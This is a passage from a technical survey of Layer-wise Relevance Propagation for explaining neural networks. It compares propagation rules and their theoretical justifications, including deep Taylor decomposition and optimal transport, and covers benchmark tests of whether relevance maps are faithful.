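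The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. In a fully connected layer, each hidden neuron receives the whole input, so equal shares don't show which parts mattered. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the rule unsuitable for these layers for this reason. In a convolutional layer, a neuron receives only a small patch, so the rule blurs the map slightly but still shows which patches mattered. The rule also makes the division independent of whether black is stored as 0 or −1. But because it ignores the weights, it gives an input with a weight of zero the same share as the rest, even though that input cannot affect the neuron. Sarpong and Commey mention this kind of failure as a general limitation of LRP under certain rules.

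The bounded-input rule, usually written zᴮ, takes account of the pixel's value and of the range it could have had. If l_i is the lowest possible value of pixel i and u_i the highest, then

R_(i←j) = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − u_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j − l_i′ w_i′j⁺ − u_i′ w_i′j⁻) · R_j

For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below its maximum. A dark pixel therefore gets credit for not suppressing a neuron that a bright one would have suppressed.

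Suppose both inputs can range from 0 to 2. For the input (2, 0), x₂ is 2 below its maximum, so h₁ divides its relevance of 4 equally between the inputs, while h₂ passes its relevance of 2 to x₁. In total, x₁ receives 4 and x₂ receives 2. For the input (2, 1), they receive 3.33 and 1.67. Montavon's tutorial uses this rule on handwritten digits, with black pixels at −1 and white pixels at 1. On a "3", the relevance map marks two horizontal bars of empty background beside the digit, where extra strokes would probably turn it into an 8.

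The bounds affect the shares, so they must match how the program stores its images. With an upper bound of 3 instead of 2, the shares for the input (2, 1) become 3 and 2. Like the z⁺-rule, this rule gives all inputs of a neuron shares of the same sign, so an input that helped to suppress the neuron cannot get a share of the opposite sign.

Here are the results of all the rules for the input (2, 1):

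| Rule in the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| w² or flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Bounded input, 0 to 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

The choice of rule alone can determine whether x₂ is shown as evidence for or against y. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 5 to 6, yet four of the seven rows give x₂ a positive share, so a positive share doesn't necessarily mean that removing the input would lower the score. Under the z⁺-rule, it means only that the input supported some neuron that supported the output.

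### Different rules in different layers

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. By 2019 most researchers who worked with image classifiers had moved to composites, which use different rules at different depths. Montavon's tutorial, which accompanies the 2019 overview of the method by Montavon and colleagues, sets one out for VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a similar pattern that had become common practice:

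| Part of the network | Montavon's tutorial | Kohlbrenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | basic | basic, or ε with a very small constant |
| Upper convolutional layers | ε, at 0.25 of the layer's root mean square | αβ, with α = 1 or 2 |
| Lower convolutional layers | γ = 0.25 | αβ, with α = 1 or 2 |
| Pixels | bounded input | flat or bounded input |

Near the output, the function still to be explained is simple enough for the basic rule. Negative contributions are also most useful here, because they separate one class from another. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they used either the basic rule or the z⁺-rule in every layer, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted much the same areas. The z⁺-rule tends to highlight whatever strongly activates the network, regardless of class.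 With a composite, each map concentrated on the right animal.

In the lower layers, relevance has to pass through many more activation functions, and the basic rule produces a speckled map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary almost like noise from one input to the next. Favouring positive contributions suppresses the speckle. It also loses some negative evidence, but this does less harm here because the upper layers have already separated the classes.

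The flat rule used at the input can also replace the αβ-rule in the lowest few convolutional layers, which makes the map coarser. In the cat photograph, the finer maps highlighted the fur pattern, while a map made with the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers marked only the general region of the animal. Both kinds of map show the same upper-layer relevance at different resolutions, so neither is more correct.

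Montavon's tutorial also treats max-pooling as average pooling during the backward pass, which divides the relevance among all activations in the patch instead of giving it all to the largest. The tutorial applies its composite to a photograph that VGG-16 scores at 11.0 for "castle". The map highlights the castle's outline as evidence for the class, and a traffic sign and a roof on the left as evidence against it.

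### Measuring the rules against each other

Before Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared them, researchers argued for composites based on how the maps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the fraction of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the box human annotators had drawn around the object. A second measure multiplied this fraction by the ratio of image area to box area, so that finding small objects counted for more. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, which often contain several kinds of object.

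| Rules | VOC, fraction in box | VOC, weighted | ImageNet, fraction in box | ImageNet, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat at the input | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

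Composites did best on the weighted measure. On ImageNet, however, the composite with α = 1 put a smaller fraction of relevance inside the box than the z⁺-rule alone did (0.690 against 0.699), so Kohlbrenner and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the alternatives. The advantage of composites is largest when the object is small or shares the image with other objects. For ImageNet objects that cover at most a quarter of the image, the best composite reached 0.397 and the z⁺-rule 0.306. On Pascal VOC, the z⁺-rule, which also marks the other objects, did worse than the basic rule.

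The measure assumes that the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and the network's score fell more when they covered the object. This supports the assumption on average, but it can still fail for a single image. The measure then rates a map poorly even if it correctly shows that the network relied on the background.

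Other kinds of network sometimes work better with different rules. Samek and colleagues explained a network that answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects. They used the z⁺-rule in every layer of its image-processing part, because it had performed better there than a composite of the αβ- and ε-rules in earlier experiments. They suggest trying the z⁺-rule first in all hidden layers of any new ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to set. For language, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the ε-rule has worked well and that the αβ- and γ-rules are better suited to the convolutional layers of vision networks.

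One comparison counts strongly against the z⁺-rule. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) studied graph networks in which each node represents a gene and exchanges information with its neighbours. They planted signals in artificial data, so they knew which nodes a good explanation should find. Some signals followed a structure, such as a hub with its neighbours, a pathway or a cascade, while others were in a single node.

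| | Structured signals: relevance on the true nodes | Structured signals: top-ranked node is a true one |
|---|---|---|
| ε- and γ-rules | about 0.93–0.98 | 1.0 |
| αβ- and z⁺-rules | about 0.55–0.67 | about 0.60–0.64 |

The networks classified the structured data perfectly, so the gap comes from the rules. When the signal was in a single node, all four rules put only 0.17 to 0.23 of the relevance on the right node, but the networks were also right only about 80% of the time. The exact figures for the ε-rule depend on the set-up. In a separate experiment in the same paper, comparing LRP with other methods, the ε-rule put 0.72 of the relevance on the true nodes of a pathway.

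The best rule may depend on network depth as much as on the type of data, so the results on images and graphs need not conflict. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed that the basic and ε-rules also work well on shallower image networks.

Losing negative evidence is a bigger problem for networks that predict quantities than for those that predict classes. Higgs and colleagues compared three rules on their small network for the Lorenz-63 equations. Maps from the ε- and γ-rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with 0.68 for the z⁺-rule. Their plotted maps used the z⁺-rule only in the penultimate layer and the ε-rule elsewhere, so changing the rule in one layer is enough to change the maps. The z⁺-rule gave extra weight to regions where the predicted values were rising. Higgs and colleagues warn that favouring one side can misrepresent the balance between opposing processes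 on which weather depends. They still consider such rules useful for studying what drives an extreme event, such as a heatwave.

### The freedom to choose, and what to report

No rule is best for every network, and a researcher can easily try several before publishing one map. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls α, β, γ and ε free "interpretability-hyperparameters", to be set or optimised. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* identifies the need to adjust these parameters to each dataset as the main problem with the modified rules. Refinements add more settings. For example, the pruning method in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composite, removes the least relevant neurons in each layer and redistributes their relevance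 to the rest. The user has to decide how much to remove, or when removing more stops being worthwhile.

Automatic tuning replaces the choice of rule with the choice of a goal to tune for. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search on 64 images to set the parameters separately for each layer of VGG-16. Tuning the αβ-rule for faithfulness, or for stability under small changes to the image, produced maps that covered broad regions, while tuning it for sparseness produced maps that traced the edges of objects in sharp positive and negative lines. The paper reports large gains in faithfulness, but those numbers are hard to use because it defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet reports averages of 1.46 for its own method and 2.24 for a rival.

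Tuning the propagation rules is reasonable when there is an independent standard to tune against, such as the planted signals in Higgins and colleagues' graphs. Choosing the rule whose map looks most sensible is risky because, if the network relies on the wrong cue, that choice may hide the fault that the map should expose.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for explaining networks that diagnose disease from tissue images. An explanation has causal validity if altering the highlighted region changes the prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding, which experts judge against established criteria. An explanation can meet one standard without the other, and Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both. They also ask whether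 explanations stay stable across scanners and tissue stains, and they match methods to clinical questions instead of naming a single best one. Their standard for transparency includes publishing the model's architecture, parameters, preprocessing and known failures.

A paper that uses LRP should also describe the backward pass. Higgs and colleagues call the rule for each layer a design choice that researchers should justify, and readers can assess that choice only if they know what it was. An adequate description of the castle map would state that it was computed from the pre-softmax score for "castle" in VGG-16, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers, the ε-rule with ε at 0.25 of the root mean square in the upper convolutional layers, the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in the lower ones, and the bounded-input rule at the pixels, with max-pooling treated as average pooling. If the αβ-rule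 is used, the description should also include its formula or the constraint on β.

It also helps to say how the settings were chosen and on which images, and to give the total of the shares next to the score. The difference between them shows how much relevance the ε-rule or the biases absorbed. Making a second map with another defensible composite takes little extra work. If the relevance of a pixel region changes sign between the two maps, as it did for x₂, a claim that the region counted for or against the decision needs other evidence, such as the result of altering the region and running the network again.

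## What the rules assume, and whether the theory supports them

Researchers were using rules to divide relevance before anyone had a theory to justify them. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes the early choice of rules as mainly heuristic and offers a theoretical foundation for it. The theory, deep Taylor decomposition, derives several of the rules from Taylor expansions, and later papers have cited it as a reason to trust the relevance maps. Any such theory has to start from the assumptions of the backward pass.

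### Assumptions behind the backward pass

LRP suits networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function that never decreases and is zero at zero, like the ReLU. An input that raises the sum then cannot lower the output, and a neuron without a bias outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, so there is no output to explain. A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 in that case, so it can have relevance to distribute among its inputs even though none of them contributed to its output. A positive bias causes the same problem in a ReLU neuron. Memory cells and attention layers multiply activations by one another, and these products are not sums with fixed weights.

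The layers do not have to form a simple chain. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) defines the backward pass for any network without loops, including those with connections that skip layers. A particular rule may still fail on such networks. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, the z⁺-rule lost a median of 45% of the score. The loss occurred at neurons that add two values, when both were negative and there was no positive contribution to receive the relevance.

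LRP also assumes that each neuron can divide its relevance locally, using only its own inputs and weights. The resulting shares cannot show that two inputs mattered only in combination. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1, is active only if both inputs are 1. The basic rule then gives the inputs equal shares, as it would if the neuron computed x₁ + x₂ and each input contributed independently.

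Conservation, the third assumption, makes sense only if a score of zero means something. Montavon and colleagues consider functions that are never negative and are zero when the object is absent. The pre-softmax scores of most classifiers have no such natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax output unchanged. Conservation also excludes very little. Montavon and colleagues show that it allows two absurd maps, one that spreads the score evenly over the image and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both maps also satisfy the second requirement in their paper, positivity, which forbids negative shares and so assumes that nothing in the image counted as evidence against the object.

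Finally, LRP treats a contribution, activation times weight, as a measure of responsibility. It therefore treats any input of zero as absent, although which value is coded as zero may be arbitrary. Suppose a program stores x₂ in the small network as x₂ − 1 and adjusts the biases to compensate. For the usual input, the stored value is now 0 instead of 1, so its share under the basic rule changes from −1 to 0. The biases absorb the −1, and the score is still 5. Sarpong and Commey point out that interpreting a contribution as a cause requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which papers rarely state.

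### From a Taylor expansion to a propagation rule

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function f by its value and slopes at a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the whole score among the pixels. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged, so that only the building's pixels receive relevance. Finding such a point for an entire deep network requires a slow search that may fail, so they expand one neuron at a time.

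The derivation starts by assuming that the relevance of neuron j is its activation times a positive constant c_j. For a ReLU neuron with the sum z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, this means

R_j = c_j · max(0, z_j)

To find a root point, start from the actual inputs and move in some direction v until the sum reaches zero. The root point is x̃_i = x_i − t·v_i, and solving for the distance t gives

t = z_j / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j

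While the neuron is active, the slope of R_j with respect to x_i is c_j w_ij. The first-order term for input i is therefore

c_j w_ij (x_i − x̃_i) = c_j w_ij · t · v_i = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · c_j z_j

Since c_j z_j is R_j, this term is a message of the familiar form:

R_(i←j) = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

The constant has dropped out, so nobody needs to know its value. Only the direction v remains to be chosen.

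The shortest path to a root follows the direction of the weights, v_i = w_ij. The numerator then becomes w_ij², which gives the w²-rule. If the inputs are outputs of ReLUs, this path may lead to negative values, which the neuron could never receive. Montavon and colleagues therefore shrink only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its size, so v_i = x_i where w_ij is positive and zero elsewhere. The numerator becomes x_i w_ij⁺, which gives the z⁺-rule. This path always reaches a root if the bias is zero or negative, because only negative contributions remain at its end. Montavon and colleagues kept biases at zero or below in the networks they trained themselves. In networks trained by others, they treated positive biases as extra neurons that receive relevance.

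In the small network, h₁ has the weights 1 and −1, a sum of 1 and a relevance of 2, so its constant is 2. For the input (2, 1), the directions give the following messages:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | to x₁ | to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Bounded input, 0 to 2 | (2, −1) | (1.33, 1.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 2.67 | −0.67 |
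| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |

Each rule compares the input with a different root point on the line x₁ = x₂, where h₁ becomes zero.

To repeat the argument one layer down, the relevance of each lower neuron must also be its activation times a constant. In a short account from 2016, Samek and colleagues show that the z⁺-rule produces a product of this kind, R_i = x_i c_i, with

c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ R_j / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j⁺

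They regard c_i as approximately constant because x_i affects it only weakly, through two nested sums. In the small network, the factors of the hidden neurons are the output weights 2 and 1, so they are exactly constant. The factor of x₁ is 3 − 2x₂/x₁, which is 2 for the input (2, 1) but 2.5 if x₁ doubles. With another layer below, the derivation would have to treat this factor as constant. A single neuron should affect sums over hundreds of neurons much less than sums over two, but the size of the remaining error depends on the network.

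Montavon and colleagues tested the approximation on a network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They judged maps based on constant factors to be similar in quality to maps from a separate model trained to predict the relevance of hidden neurons. Their method needed less tuning from one network to another than the original LRP rules, but the original rules produced sharper maps that put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for this advantage to future work.

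### The critique of the derivation

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion of the network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region the gradient may be quite different, and there is no bound on the error. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) starts from this fact and proves that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the set of permissible root points. They must still lie within the linear region of the network above, which can be tiny in deep networks.

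The rules do not ensure that root points stay inside the region. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. They checked whether the gradient at each root matched the gradient at the input, which is necessary for the two points to share a region. Every rule they tested had root points that failed this check, and for one rule only 38.7% passed. They argue that using an untrained network was acceptable because a single inconsistent network disproves a general claim.

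The constancy assumption has the same limit. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the factor c_j cannot be constant for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. It could be approximately constant near one input if the root point stays in the region where the gradient is constant.

Their two central results concern how the root point moves when the input changes slightly. If the root points of all layers stay fixed, the recursion reduces to

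R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Apart from the first term, this is gradient × input measured from x̃ instead of from zero. It can jump wherever the gradient jumps, although Montavon and colleagues had sought something steadier. If the root points move with the input, the speed of their movement enters the relevance of the layers below. The theory sets no limit on that speed, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any map.

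Even for h₁ alone, the choice of direction allows any division of relevance between x₁ and x₂. The direction (0, −1) raises x₂ until h₁ reaches zero at (2, 2), which is within the permitted range of 0 to 2. The formula then assigns all the relevance, 2, to x₂, the input that lowered h₁. For any other division into fractions s₁ and s₂, setting v_i = s_i / w_ij makes the formula return those fractions.

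The rules are therefore "derived" only in a weak sense. The formula follows once a direction is chosen, but choosing the direction amounts to choosing the rule. Requiring the root point to be a possible input excludes some directions but leaves more than one. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theoretic method of dividing credit that is the only one to satisfy four stated conditions. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result. Replacing ReLUs with smooth functions would remove the linear regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative whose behaviour is unclear.

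The method's developers had conceded part of this before the critique appeared. Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody can list every property a meaningful map should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest implicitly. Samek and colleagues accepted that no single rule serves all models and datasets equally well. Their argument that the factor is approximately constant also allows a more modest reading of the theory, in which the derivation explains a simplified neuron whose factor is fixed. For that neuron, the expansion is exact at any of the root points in the table. Experiments then have to test how well the simplified neuron approximates the real network.

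The other defence is that composites work better in practice than the z⁺-rule alone. Sixt and Landgraf accept that composites respond to the choice of class, but object that this relies on convolutional layers processing distant parts of the image separately. With the z⁺-rule in all convolutional layers, the map within each part of the image is essentially fixed. If the last of these layers has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can only brighten or dim the cells of an 8 × 8 grid.

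### Testing the rules against general axioms

Rules can also be judged by whether they have the properties that any good attribution should have. Sarpong and Commey list several such properties as axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the shares to add up to the prediction minus its value at a reference input, which is normally taken to be zero for LRP. Most of the rules are complete in networks without biases, and the previous section describes the exceptions. When Gibaru and Nyiri counted the biases of VGG-16 as extra inputs, the biases received on average 92% of the score under the basic rule and 16% under the z⁺-rule. Under the basic rule, a map of the pixels alone therefore accounts for only 8% of the score on average, even though the shares of the pixels and biases together add up to the full score.

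Two further axioms require an input that the function ignores to receive zero, and networks that compute the same function to produce the same map. A network with three hidden neurons can test both:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₂)

y = a − b + c

Since a − b is always x₁ − x₂, the output is x₁ for all non-negative inputs, and x₂ has no effect. For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 2. With the basic rule in the upper layer, a and c each receive a relevance of 1. The shares of the inputs depend on the lower rule:

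| Rule in the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0 |
| γ = 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 1 |
| w² | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The simpler network y = ReLU(x₁) has the same outputs for non-negative inputs, and all four rules assign the full score of 2 to x₁. Three of the four therefore fail both axioms. The w²-rule assigns three quarters of the score to an input that has no effect on the output.

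The basic rule passes because it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, and the gradient depends only on the function. This holds except where a ReLU switches on or off. For example, at (2, 2) a and b are zero, so all the relevance goes through c, and even the basic rule assigns all of it to x₂.

Sarpong and Commey's sensitivity axiom requires any feature that changes the prediction to receive nonzero relevance. The γ-rule with γ = 0.5 violates this axiom in the original small network, where x₂ affects the score but receives zero relevance.

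One can reject the requirement that networks computing the same function have the same relevance map. The network with three neurons uses x₂ in its intermediate steps, and someone tracing the computation may want to see that. But a map that shows this can't also serve as evidence about which inputs affect the output. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method satisfies even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep.

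### Relevance as optimal transport

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a different foundation based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Its entropic version also penalises departures from a reference pattern. It measures them with relative entropy, which is larger the further one set of proportions is from another and zero only when the two agree.

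Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections that must satisfy conservation. Many flows do, so to select one, they take a reference value for each connection from the forward pass and turn the values at each neuron into proportions. They then look for the conserving flow whose proportions have the lowest relative entropy to the reference. They prove that exactly one such flow exists, provided the reference values at each neuron do not add up to zero.

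The choice of reference determines the rule. The basic rule distributes relevance in proportion to the contributions, the z⁺-rule uses only the positive contributions, and the αβ-rule weights positive and negative contributions separately. For h₁, the basic rule's proportions are 2 and −1.

Relative entropy normally compares proportions that are zero or positive, but the basic rule can assign negative shares, so Gibaru and Nyiri extend the measure. They compare absolute sizes, which for h₁ are 2/3 and 1/3, and add a condition on the signs. Without this condition, a flow with positive shares of 2/3 and 1/3 would fit equally well. For rules with a non-negative reference, the flow also describes a random walk from the output back to the inputs, but this interpretation does not hold for the basic rule.

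Because the formulation makes conservation an explicit constraint, it also repairs the αβ-rule for neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The repaired rule divides such a neuron's relevance among those contributions. In the small network with α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ then passes back 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, so the inputs receive 6 and −1 instead of 8 and 0.

Gibaru and Nyiri also prove that the z⁺-rule stays continuous at an isolated ReLU switch, where the basic rule can jump, although every rule may jump when a different input to a max-pooling layer becomes the largest. They added faint noise to 40 photographs and ran them through VGG-16. The median change in the relevance maps was 1.5% for the basic rule and 0.06% for the z⁺-rule. This is a reason to prefer the z⁺-rule when stability matters.

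The theorem is a much weaker argument for using one rule rather than another. The minimum relative entropy is always zero, so the best flow copies the reference proportions at every neuron. Anyone who already prefers the z⁺-rule can get it back by supplying positive contributions as the reference. The reference thus plays the same role as the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful map. On VGG-16, every rule they tested except the basic one ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the runner-up.

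A variant of the problem, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, does involve a trade-off, because it compares the amounts on individual connections instead of the proportions at each neuron, and the flow usually cannot match the reference on every connection. In an example with one input, two hidden neurons and a score of 5, the z⁺-rule sends 4 through the first hidden neuron and the Sinkhorn rule sends 3.33. Multiplying that neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged. The z⁺-rule still sends 4, but the Sinkhorn rule sends about 4.29. The Sinkhorn rule also took 22 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.16 for the z⁺-rule, and its maps were less faithful.

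## Testing whether a relevance map reflects the network

Theory doesn't settle which propagation rule to use, so a relevance map needs experimental support. Looking at the map is a poor test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without access to the network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, so a map can evidently look sensible just because it follows the image's outlines.

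### Altering the highest-ranked pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should make the score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tried this by flipping pixels in black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, replaced the regions with random colours in order of relevance, and recorded the score f after each step. Their measure is the average fall in the score, called the area over the perturbation curve:

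AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. In the small network, the input (2, 1) has a score of 5. Setting x₁ to zero first and then x₂ gives scores of 5, 1 and 0, so the falls are 0, 4 and 5 and their average is 3. In the opposite order, the scores are 5, 6 and 0 and the average fall is 1.33, so a map that ranks x₁ first does better.

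Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions per photograph, or 15.7% of its area, in 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. LRP produced a larger average fall in the classifier's score on all three than sensitivity analysis or deconvolution, an older backward method that discards negative signals. The ε-rule did slightly better than the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, sensitivity analysis did worse than replacing regions in random order.

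AOPC uses only the order of the pixels. Six of the seven rules compared earlier on the small network rank x₁ first, so all six get an AOPC of 3, although they disagree about whether x₂ counts for or against the output. A good result is evidence for a map's ranking, but not for the signs or sizes of the shares.

A more serious objection is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. Samek and colleagues gave a similar reason for the poor result of sensitivity analysis on SUN397, where they said the network's gradients were unreliable because it had learned from a different set of photographs. The score of a photograph with a hundred patches of coloured noise may fall because the picture has become strange, whether or not the network had relied on the missing pixels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020)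 raises this objection against the pixel test, which Samek had helped to develop. Comparing with a random order helps only partly, since noise concentrated on one object may have a different effect from noise scattered over the image.

One remedy is to alter the image more gently. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same photograph. Several LRP variants still clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so LRP's advantage in this test doesn't depend on using noise. Other researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and retrain the network so that it adapts to the gaps. Arras and colleagues object that this tests a different network from the one being explained.

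In some fields, even a mild alteration can produce an impossible input. Higgs and colleagues point out that temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another, so changing only one may produce weather that could never occur. They suggest altering physically connected variables together. With game-playing agents, researchers can change the game itself instead of the picture, as a later section describes.

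### Tasks with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided altering images by building a task in which the location of the answer is known. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the relevance should fall on that sphere. Another question about the same scene can have a different target, so a map that marks every conspicuous object scores poorly.

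The main results come from 39,761 questions about single objects. The network answered 98.2% of them correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored maps only for those answers, using two measures. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the map's relevance that lies inside the target. For rank accuracy, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the target contains and calculated the fraction inside the target.

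| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best setting | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP, z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The best LRP setting used the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. Using the ε-rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it in every layer worked very poorly.

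These figures show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for scoring. In ordinary use, nobody has the right answers to tune against. The settings matter a lot for integrated gradients, whose mass accuracy dropped from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black image as the reference.

The benchmark also assumes that the network uses only the target itself to answer. The network might identify a sphere partly from its shadow, which lies outside the target's outline. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions about colour alone, which have to be answered from the object. LRP's mass accuracy rose only slightly, to 0.87, which suggests that shadows had little effect on the main result.

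Knowing the right answer to a task doesn't tell us how a network reached it, so a relevance map can be right about the network but a poor guide to where the signal is. Suppose x₁ contains a signal plus some interference, and x₂ contains only the interference. The neuron h₁ in the small network computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal. For the input (2, 1), the signal is 1, and the basic rule divides it into 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Someone looking for the signal would call the −1 a mistake because x₂ contains none of it, but the neuron's output does depend on x₂.

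Higgs and colleagues faced the same problem with their forecasting network for the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations determine exactly how a small change in the starting state affects the later state. They multiplied these exact derivatives by the starting state to get a reference for LRP and gradient × input, and built other references for gradients and for integrated gradients. The sizes of each method's shares had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with those in its own reference, excluding the version of LRP with the z⁺-rule in one layer. Correlations with references for a different kind of explanation were only 0.19 to 0.33.

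This makes Lorenz-63 one of the few recent benchmarks for LRP in which the reference comes from outside the network. But it favors propagation rules close to gradient × input, because the reference for LRP is the gradient × input formula with exact gradients in place of the network's.

The relevance maps also agreed least with the equations where the network forecast best. In the stable parts of the system, small errors grow slowly, so a network can predict well even if it responds to the inputs in the wrong way. A mismatch there may come from the network, in which case a faithful map should show it. Known-answer tests can therefore fail to distinguish an inaccurate map from a faithful map of a flawed network, even when the network's accuracy on the task is high.

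### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the original. If a map hardly changes, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned. In a second version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a map stays the same for this network, it doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

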